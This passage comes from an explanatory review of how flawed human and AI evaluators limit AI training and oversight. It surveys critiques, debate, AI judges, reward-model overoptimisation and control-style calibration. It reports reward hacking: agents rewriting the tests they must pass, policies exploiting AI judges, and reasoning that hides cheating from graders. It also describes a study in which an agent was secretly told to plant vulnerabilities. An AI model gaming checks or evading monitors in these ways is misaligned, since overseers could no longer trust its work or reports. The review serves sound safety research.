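|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

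With subtasks, overall accuracy rose by two points, but people corrected 40% fewer of Gemini's errors. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this loss, which matters because an evaluator who approves correct answers but misses wrong ones gives the developer little information beyond the model's own answer. On agent plans that were unsafe, panels were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

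In a dataset about deception, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. On two of the eight datasets, the assistants had no web search, although the comparison models did. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, got a milder result when they showed people two candidate answers from GPT-5-mini on questions where that model was least sure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

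### Evidence without a verdict

Hiding an AI's verdict prevents people from copying it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, with people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Its verdicts on these sentences were right only 60.5% of the time.

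Showing people only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided people. (The figures for these two cases imply an unaided average of about 67%, not 69.3%, so the gain may be closer to six points than four.) Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right but lowered accuracy significantly when the fact-checker was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

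Quotations show the evaluator facts that the sentence alone doesn't contain, and leave the evaluator to draw the conclusion. But whoever selects the quotations can still mislead by omission, and this fact-checker had no incentive to do so.

### Written critiques

OpenAI tested critiques on an easier task several years earlier. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People who could read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who couldn't. The gain was similar for flaws that other people had planted to make summaries misleading.

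McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one. The contractors then compared and rated critiques of the altered programs, and CriticGPT learned to write the kind they rated highly. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

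CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors reviewing code alone, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than unaided contractors and made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone.

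The balance between real and false alarms depends on how common bugs are. Suppose 10 programs in 100 have a serious bug, and a critic flags 80% of those and 20% of the sound ones. It then flags 8 buggy programs and 18 sound ones. An evaluator who checks each complaint can find the bugs in those 8 by reading 26 programs instead of 100. But if the evaluator trusts the critic without checking, 18 sound programs will be marked down, and training on those ratings will discourage whatever the critic wrongly flags.

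OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference between these rates overstates how much reading the critiques helped people find problems, because CriticGPT had also picked out the suspicious answers for them.

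McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help train a better model, and they warn that critics could give evaluators new shared biases. AI code review has since become routine at some companies, including the one that He and colleagues studied.

### Debate

In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Its supporters hope that a judge who can't find the flaw in a false argument will recognise it when an equally capable opponent points it out. Debate is therefore meant to counter judges' blind spots and their bias towards confident, persuasive answers. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

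Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half of the 507 human judges began with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

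The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker than it looks from these figures. The debate group started below 50%, so random guessing would also have improved its score. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 90 and 80 people, and in groups of that size a nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be chance. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time also provides only about 0.02 bits of information per verdict. Pooling verdicts helped, with accuracy rising from 43.1% to 62.5% when small groups voted after reading a debate. Discussing the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further.

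Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a larger comparison, with 68 people making 448 judgements in each format on claims about COVID-19. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single advisor, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. According to the published counts, judges with a single advisor ended up right 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Only about half of the judges who were right at first kept their answer after a wrong advisor contradicted them.

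A real assistant is wrong less than half the time. If people reacted the same way to an advisor that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% with debate. But they would still be right only 37% of the time when the advisor was wrong. Debate's 70% applies whichever answer the assistant would have given, because a debate always includes both sides. Debate may therefore be worse for everyday advice and better for catching a model's mistakes.

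Earlier experiments used debate for a different purpose. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan et al. (2024) had models debate questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for a naive baseline. Much of this gain may come from debaters giving the judges information they lacked. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a trial in which competitive human debaters replaced the models, and debate again beat consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors under consultancy arose because the advisor obscured the relevant evidence.

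*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as judges, so its results don't show how people would respond. Debate beat consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline, and they found no clear advantage for debate over judges answering alone. In the fact-checking trial at Google DeepMind, the group shown two opposing AI reports on each sentence did about as well as people without help. Jain and colleagues suggest that this group may have ignored both reports.

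### Checking one part at a time

Splitting a task into parts helps with evaluators' limited bandwidth, because someone who can't verify a long answer in ten minutes may be able to verify the two claims it depends on. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and answer them all. The model passed the subtasks on which its confidence was low, about a fifth, to a person and then combined the answers.

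This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on factual questions that required searching. It lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions and made no difference in detecting deception. The test set had only 122 questions from eight sources, so each figure is based on a few dozen questions at most.

Splitting the task failed on deception because the subtasks didn't cover it. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People could answer every subtask correctly without considering that question, and an evaluator who saw only the subtasks would have had trouble noticing the omission.

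A model can also leave people too little to do. On one of the datasets that Shi and colleagues used, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

### Rubrics, practice and time

A rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer, should reduce the noise that arises when one rater cares most about accuracy and another about tone. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more about critiques when they could see a description of the bug that the critique should have found. Such a description is closer to an answer key than to a general rubric, though, and raters can agree and still be wrong. If a rubric for medical answers leaves out drug interactions, raters who follow it closely will all overlook them, so the rubric will have replaced some independent errors with a shared one.

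Practice seems to help more than most AI aids. Unaided raters in the fact-checking trials were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, after the same pool of raters had done more fact-checking. There was no control group, so part of the rise could come from weaker raters dropping out. In the later round, quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered it. A developer who tests an aid on beginners may therefore give experienced raters an aid that makes them less accurate.

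Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people took didn't consistently make them more accurate, and the contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI missed many bugs despite spending 50 minutes on each program. Neither study varied time alone, however, and more time should reduce careless errors and let people look at more of the output. It probably helps someone who hasn't finished reading, as in Wen and colleagues' three-minute task, more than someone who doesn't know the subject.

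### AI judges instead of people

Developers can also replace human evaluators with AI judges, which cost little and answer in seconds, so they ease the limits on bandwidth and reduce delay. AI judges can also be as accurate as people. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet did slightly better than panels of people. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

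The weakness of AI judges lies in which errors they make. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The number of independent judges that would supply as much information is

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

As with human raters, adding more judges helps only up to a limit. Because the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, any number of judges is equivalent to at most 1/0.21, or 4.8, independent ones. The errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated still, even when the judges came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two AI systems, one looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

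*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more closely correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or architecture. Switching to a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cheaper, faster models built for scoring, and found that language models repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, because human raters had disagreed about part of the material.

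Shared errors matter most when one of the models is the policy in training. If the policy and its judge both treat a false claim as true, the judge will approve it every time, and training will reinforce it. People's errors overlap less with a model's. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. If someone could always tell which of two sources was right, combining people with Sonnet would give 78% accuracy, and combining the two models about 75%.

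Nobody can always tell which source is right, and simple rules for choosing between sources fall far short of that ideal. Across 260 combinations of dataset and method, relying on whichever source seemed more trustworthy was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source throughout. Jain and colleagues did better because their AI fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Sending its least confident verdicts to people raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people also saw quotations. Practice may explain some of that last gain, since the same combination of AI and people reached 90.3% without the quotations in the later round. But Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence on deception questions didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all.

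AI judges also gain less from debate than people do. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

### Can evaluators trust the aid?

The main objection to AI assistance is that the aid may fail in the same places as the model it is meant to check. The drop in corrected errors in Shi and colleagues' study fits this objection. An aid can also mislead people by omitting a serious flaw, because they may assume there isn't one. Saunders and colleagues found evidence that even their large models could recognise flaws that their critiques didn't mention.

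One response is debate, in which a second model argues against the first. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single advisor and 8.6% of sessions with debate. However, the debaters in both recent trials were copies of the same model, so a shared misconception could weaken the argument for the correct answer. Training can also teach debaters to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this happened even as accuracy in mathematics improved, but they also cite another in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback.

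Developers can instead use a critic that was trained separately from the model it criticises. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a project on labelling data with AI, critiques from a different model worked better than self-critiques, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. Using a separate critic reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, as the correlations between companies' models show.

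The most useful response is to test the aid on tasks with known answers. OpenAI did this by inserting bugs, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides examples of flawed reasoning in which experts have marked the errors. It also describes "sandwiching", in which researchers choose tasks where the model outperforms unaided evaluators but experts can still check the result. Such tests should report evaluators' accuracy separately for cases where the model is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one from 36.7% to 20.6%, a developer would need about 120 wrong answers in each group. A model that errs on a third of questions produces that many in about 360 questions, but one that errs on 2% needs 6,000, so planting errors becomes more worthwhile as models improve.

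However, planted errors may differ from real ones. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted were, on average, more severe and harder to find than those people had already caught in ChatGPT's code. Known answers are also unavailable when a model does work that no expert can check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments on four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, although debate did best.

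In the table below, "none found" means that no trial with human judges isolated the aid's effect on accuracy.

| Aid | Flaw it mainly addresses | Trials with human judges | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written critiques | Blind spots | More flaws and bugs found | False alarms |
| Quotations without a verdict | Blind spots | 69.3% → 73.3%, but no gain for practised raters | Selective evidence |
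| Candidate answers | Bandwidth | Mixed overall; fewer model errors corrected in the larger trial | Over-reliance |
| Debate | Blind spots, bias | Gains of 7 and 16 points in two trials, none in a third | Persuasive false arguments |
| Subtasks | Bandwidth | Large gains and losses, depending on the task | Leaving out the main question |
| Rubrics | Noise | None found | Shared omissions |
| Practice | Noise | 75.1% → 82.7%, without a control group | Fixed habits |
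| More time | Noise, bandwidth | None found | Delay |
| AI judges | Bandwidth, delay | Not an aid to people; about as accurate as panels of three | Errors shared with the model being judged |

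## How can training and oversight be designed around evaluators who remain flawed?

Critiques, debate and practice can help evaluators find more errors, but some will always get past them, so developers also have to design the rest of the feedback loop around flawed evaluators. They can optimise less aggressively, respond to uncertainty, add other sensors, keep one measurement out of training, or restrict an agent based on its track record.

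### Stopping early and staying close

A developer would like to stop training when true quality peaks, but the training score keeps climbing past that point, so it doesn't show where the peak is. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. At the same distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the training score without measurably improving true quality, which made the score more misleading. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

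A KL limit also doesn't transfer between methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n selection did for a similar improvement. Methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model, still need a stopping point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

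A better signal for when to stop training may help. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop, and this beat a KL penalty in a test with Llama2-7B, although GPT-4 rather than people judged the results.

### When a small change earns a huge reward

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, on the assumption that the reward model is fairly accurate there and the policy can't gain much from the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

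Suppose the reward model overrates a response by more than t points with probability 1/t³. A policy could behave like the starting model except that it gives these overrated responses 10/t of the time. The last column shows the most that any policy could gain at the same KL if the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Overrated by more than | Share of responses at the start | Share in the new policy | KL | Rise in average reward | Largest rise with normal errors |
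|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 points | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 points | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 | 0.2 |

Average reward rises by about 15 points in every row while the KL shrinks towards zero, so however high β is set, some of these policies still gain more reward than they lose to the KL penalty. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the new policy's responses are no better than before.

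The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one, since it would rarely sample a response that the starting model gives once in a billion attempts. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts and searching for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result. Giving the best text from the search 1% of the time would have raised average reward by about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. The models were fairly small, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

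If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. But real errors probably do depend on quality. In one of their examples, the reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors on middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet strong selection picks middling responses with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues say that quality ends up at the average, though their example implies one standard deviation above it.)

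Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure but hides real differences between outcomes beyond the cap. A trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for losing a fortune as for losing slightly more than the cap, so it would have no incentive to avoid the larger loss.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a KL penalty slows training and that some recent models omit it when a fixed rule supplies the reward. They steer training away from sharp peaks in the reward instead. Suppose an AI judge gives a wrong answer full marks only if the answer has one particular format. A slight change of format then changes the reward a great deal while quality stays the same, so the peak is probably an error. The method maximises

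average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how steeply the average reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters, and γ sets the penalty's strength. In one run on school mathematics problems, the gradient grew as the model began to exploit its AI judge and the true reward collapsed. Penalising the gradient prevented this, and the method also beat a KL penalty in several other experiments. But a general preference for long or confident answers needn't create a sharp peak in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the method avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong.

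### Using disagreement as a warning

A developer can train several reward models, for example on different samples of the ratings, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. A simple way to make the reward cautious is to take the average of the models' scores and subtract a multiple of the scores' standard deviation.

Suppose five reward models score one answer at 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, and another at 1, 2, 5, 6 and 6. The second answer has a higher average, 4 rather than 3, but its standard deviation is 2.1. If the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the first answer gets 2.9 and the second gets 1.9. A policy then gains little from a response that only some of the models overrate.

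Errors that reward models share don't appear as disagreement between them. If each model's error has standard deviation σ and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the typical spread between the models is σ√(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the spread is about a third of the real error. For example, reward models trained on ratings that favour confident answers will all score a confident wrong answer highly.

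Disagreement between reward models can also show where human review would be most useful. Suppose three of five equally credible models give a 90% chance that an evaluator will prefer A, and the other two give a 10% chance. The evaluator's choice then provides about 0.51 bits of information about which models are right. If all five give a 50% chance, the choice provides none, because neither answer would favour one model over another. A developer who sent evaluators the comparisons with predictions closest to 50% would waste their time on cases like this.

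The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to direct human feedback to the cases where a model is least certain. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues showed people the pairs of clips on which their reward predictors disagreed most, which made performance worse on some tasks. Two other groups, Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, sent people an AI's least confident answers, which helped on some tasks but not on others.

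If people review only the cases that a system is unsure about, they never see the ones it gets wrong with confidence. A developer can protect against this by setting aside some review time for random cases. A random sample of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of cases, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

### Why one corrupted signal can't repair itself

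Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In their model, each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent sees

observed reward = C_s(R(s))

The corruption function C_s can differ from state to state. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the corruption can take any form, no agent can reliably learn the true reward. For any explanation of the agent's observations, we can construct another by replacing every true reward R with 1 − R and changing the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves identically in both. Its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so doing well in one means doing badly in the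 other. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar reversal to show that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants.

Even knowing that corruption is rare may not help. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds where only two states are corrupt, yet an agent that tries to infer the true reward does almost as badly as possible. The agent learns about each state only while it is there, so it has no evidence against a corrupt state's high reward.

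The problem becomes solvable if the agent can observe a state's reward from other states. The agent needs either one viewpoint that is known to be safe, or more than 2q viewpoints of which at most q are corrupt. For example, three viewpoints are enough if at most one is corrupt, because the majority is always right.

A user who rates a chatbot during a persuasive conversation is like the robot whose reward sensor fails in the shower, because the conversation can distort the rating. An expert who checks the chatbot's claims without reading its arguments has a different viewpoint, as does a customer who rates a purchase after using it. Five people who read the same persuasive answer don't give five independent viewpoints. Everitt and colleagues designed the use of different viewpoints as a remedy for faulty sensors, and they say that people's systematic misjudgements probably need different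 assumptions.

Where no second viewpoint exists, an agent can still use quantilisation, which means choosing at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the highest. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one corrupt option that is worthless but scores 1. Always choosing the highest score could leave the agent with no reward. If it instead picks at random from the roughly 32 options that score at least 0.968, its average true reward will be about 0.94 or more. This works only when corrupt options are rare among the high scorers. If evaluators overrate a third of the best-scoring answers, a random choice will pick an overrated one a third of the time.

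### Tests and proof checkers

Verifiable rewards can correct some of the errors that people share, because a confident tone doesn't affect a program that runs code or checks a proof. But the program checks only what somebody specified. Wang and colleagues point out that rewards for correct final answers don't depend on how the model reached them. A model that guesses on a four-option question earns full reward a quarter of the time, even if its reasoning is invented. Wang and colleagues also list agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

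Even simple rewards for mathematics can combine several goals. Developers often add points for putting the answer in a format the checker can read, and a model may focus on the format at the expense of the mathematics. Ackermann and colleagues report that their gradient penalty reduced this problem.

A formal proof checker leaves much less room for error because it verifies every step, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. For code, reliability depends heavily on the tests. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding programs for passing two simple tests produced programs that misled human reviewers. No complete test exists for qualities such as tact or good judgement.

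### Keeping a measurement out of training

Once training rewards a measurement, a high score may mean only that the policy has learned to score high. In the earlier example, the reward model gave the top response out of 100 a score of 5.6, but its true value was only 1.1. Suppose an auditor's errors are as large as the reward model's but independent of them. If the auditor scores the top response for each of 100 prompts, the average will be about 1.1, give or take 0.2. The auditor is no more accurate on any single response, but its average isn't inflated because the responses were selected using the reward model's scores, not the auditor's.

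A case in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows why a separate measurement is useful. An optimisation process rewrote an AI system's instructions, and the share of explanations that passed an AI judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects hadn't changed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise recommends testing the finished system with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts instead of relying on the reward model's score.

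A held-out measurement becomes less reliable as developers use it to make decisions about a model. If a developer audits 20 equally good versions of a model in this way and releases the one with the best result, its audit score will overstate its quality by about 0.4 points on average. Using audits to decide when to stop training has the same effect, so the final check needs fresh prompts and, ideally, different auditors. Auditors who share the raters' biases will also overrate the same responses, even if their judgements are never used in training.

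The same principle applies to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If graders penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. This removes direct pressure on the reasoning, but training on answers alone can still change it indirectly and make it less informative, because the same parameters produce both.

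When monitoring reveals a problem, retraining the model until the monitor stops detecting it would turn the monitor into a training signal. It is safer to find and correct the flawed reward that caused the behaviour, then check whether the monitor still detects the problem. This doesn't help if the developer overrides the warning, as OpenAI did when its expert testers raised doubts about the GPT-4o update.

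### Adjusting caution from observed errors

Developers can also let an agent's record determine how much freedom it has. In the method of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, an agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score. One of them is a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, also score each action. An action's penalty is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default. The system picks the action with the highest

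utility − λ × penalty

A larger λ makes the system more cautious, and after each action the system updates it:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the target violation rate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each violation raises λ by 0.285 and each action without a violation lowers it by 0.015. These changes cancel out when one in every 20 actions causes a violation.

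Overman and Bayati prove that the average violation rate over n actions is at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1) / n

Here λ_safe is a level of caution at which the system always chooses the default. The proof makes no assumption about which situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

They also prove bounds for imperfect feedback. If reports of violations arrive up to D actions late, the bound rises by D/n. If the recorded losses contain noise that averages to zero, the bound rises by a term proportional to 1/√n, with high probability. Both terms shrink toward zero as n grows. If the errors don't average to zero, the bound rises by up to the size of the largest error, however long the system runs. The table shows each term in percentage points, with λ_safe − λ_start = 3 and η = 0.3. The noise column is calculated for a noise level of 0.5 and a 95% guarantee.

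| Actions | Start-up | Delay of 60 actions | Zero-mean noise | Errors of up to 3 points that may all lean one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.7 | 20.0 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 300,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The result for delay is compatible with the chatbot example, in which late complaints caused growing swings, because the guarantee covers only the long-run average. It allows periods of recklessness if later periods of caution offset them. The system also has a safe default to fall back on, which the chatbot's developer didn't have.

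Bias has the same effect here as in the thermostat that settled at 18°C. If reviewers miss half of all violations, a system with a target violation rate of 5% can settle at a real rate of 10%, because only half of the violations are recorded. In Anthropic's coding study, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that detection rate, the same target could permit a real violation rate of 37%.

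Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each, using different amounts of effort. Half the time, they secretly instructed the agent to insert a vulnerability into the highest-effort patch. Ten reviewers, all instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing a few random files from the project.

| Choice of patch | Patches with a vulnerability | Problems solved |
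|---|---|---|
| Always the lowest-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, with a 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the highest-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets, but the reviewers may have contributed little. A developer could ignore them and choose the highest-effort patch for a random 9% of the problems and the lowest-effort patch for the rest. About 5% of the chosen patches would then contain a vulnerability. About 13.5% of the problems would be solved, only two or three fewer out of 300 than with the reviewers. The method did better in a text-based game with ethical choices, where setting a 15% target cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's score.

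The software test also used perfect feedback to adjust λ, because the researchers knew which patches contained a vulnerability. It therefore shows that the method can hold a target with weak reviewers, but it didn't test whether the method can do so when reports of what went wrong are biased. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in practice, information about true outcomes is often infrequent or comes from another fallible judge. They also say the method suits long-run violation rates better than very rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after harm has occurred.

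## Where does the comparison with a sensor break down?

Engineers' theorems about noise, delay and stability apply directly to the feedback loop around an AI system if that loop is similar enough to the one around a furnace. Otherwise, they are only a guide to what to check.

### The case for borrowing from engineers

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that control theory should be central to alignment research. Much of that research reports results from one particular model, which are hard to generalise, whereas control theory could provide guarantees for a whole class of systems. Perrier also proposes a shared ten-layer map, from computer hardware up to society, that shows where each safeguard acts. Because human supervision is scarce, Perrier suggests getting more out of it with estimation methods such as the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track spacecraft.

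Some people argue that developers whose AI models help to build the next models might not need to get the first one exactly right, as long as they can measure and correct each new version. They compare this to flying a rocket to Mars. A rocket that left Earth at a slightly wrong angle and never adjusted its course would miss by millions of kilometres, so engineers measure its deviation during the flight and correct it instead of relying on a perfect launch.

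Barrett and colleagues use a hazard analysis from safety engineering that needs no equations of motion. An analyst lists the losses to prevent, maps who controls what and using which feedback, and then asks how each control action could be unsafe. For example, someone might fail to act, act needlessly, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. Barrett and colleagues don't claim that this finds every hazard, and they don't address whether the AI is aligned.

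### What a Kalman filter assumes

A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of something it can't observe directly, along with a variance that says how uncertain the estimate is. It predicts the next reading, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and moves the estimate part of the way:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − predicted reading)

K = variance of estimate / (variance of estimate + variance of noise)

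Suppose the filter estimates an answer's quality at 5 out of 10 with a variance of 4, and raters' noise also has a variance of 4. K is then 0.5, so a rating of 8 raises the estimate to 6.5, and the estimate's variance falls to 2. For the next rating K is a third, so another 8 raises the estimate to 7.

The filter is the best possible linear estimator if we know how the hidden quantity changes, how readings depend on it, and how large the noise is. The noise must also average to zero and be independent of both the hidden quantity and the noise in other readings, but it doesn't have to be normally distributed.

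Human ratings violate the conditions on noise. Suppose the answer deserves a 6, but every rater adds a point for its confident tone. After 400 ratings, the filter's estimate is about 7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true value is ten standard deviations away, and further ratings shrink the standard deviation without correcting the estimate.

Engineers can sometimes estimate a sensor's bias as an additional unknown. *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (2015) describes a battery whose current sensor was off by 100 milliamps. A filter that didn't account for this bias had an error of about 2.8% in its estimate of the battery's charge, and a more elaborate filter that also estimated the bias reduced the error to 0.43%. When the current and voltage sensors were both biased, it was hard to tell the two biases apart.

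Sometimes a bias can be detected only when the system moves in a certain way. According to *A Simple Observer for Gyro and Accelerometer Biases in Land Navigation Systems* (2015), an accelerometer's bias can't be distinguished from an error in the vehicle's estimated tilt while the vehicle drives in a straight line. A better algorithm doesn't help, because the system's dynamics and the available measurements determine whether the bias is observable (*An Intuitive Approach to Inertial Sensor Bias Estimation*, 2012).

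The equivalent of turning a sensor, for human evaluators, is changing an answer's tone while keeping its claims the same. This shows how much tone affects ratings, but not whether the tone misled evaluators or they simply liked it.

Perrier's own example also has a blind spot. It tracks all of a model's parameters from one score, which is a fixed weighted sum of them plus independent noise. If there are two parameters and the score is their sum, raising one by a point and lowering the other by a point changes neither this score nor any later one. In the oscillator from the first section, an observer can infer velocity because it affects later positions. Here no parameter affects another, so the score never gives any information about their difference. Random training noise keeps changing that difference, and the filter's uncertainty about it grows without limit, so the steady solution Perrier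 gives exists only in special cases, such as a model with one parameter. This uncertainty would be harmless if the score covered everything that mattered.

### People partly decide what is good

The equation y = h(x) + b + v assumes that a correct reading exists and that b measures the distance from it. A thermometer doesn't make a room warm, but a joke is good for someone largely because that person finds it funny, so it is unclear what the correct reading of a joke would be. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, the cyberneticist von Foerster contrasts an observer who watches the world go by with one who takes part in what happens. A person rating their own conversation is clearly the second kind.

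The objection is weaker where the facts don't depend on the evaluator, such as whether a patch deletes the backups. People can also be wrong about what they will value, as were the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study who lowered their ratings after learning how their purchases had turned out.

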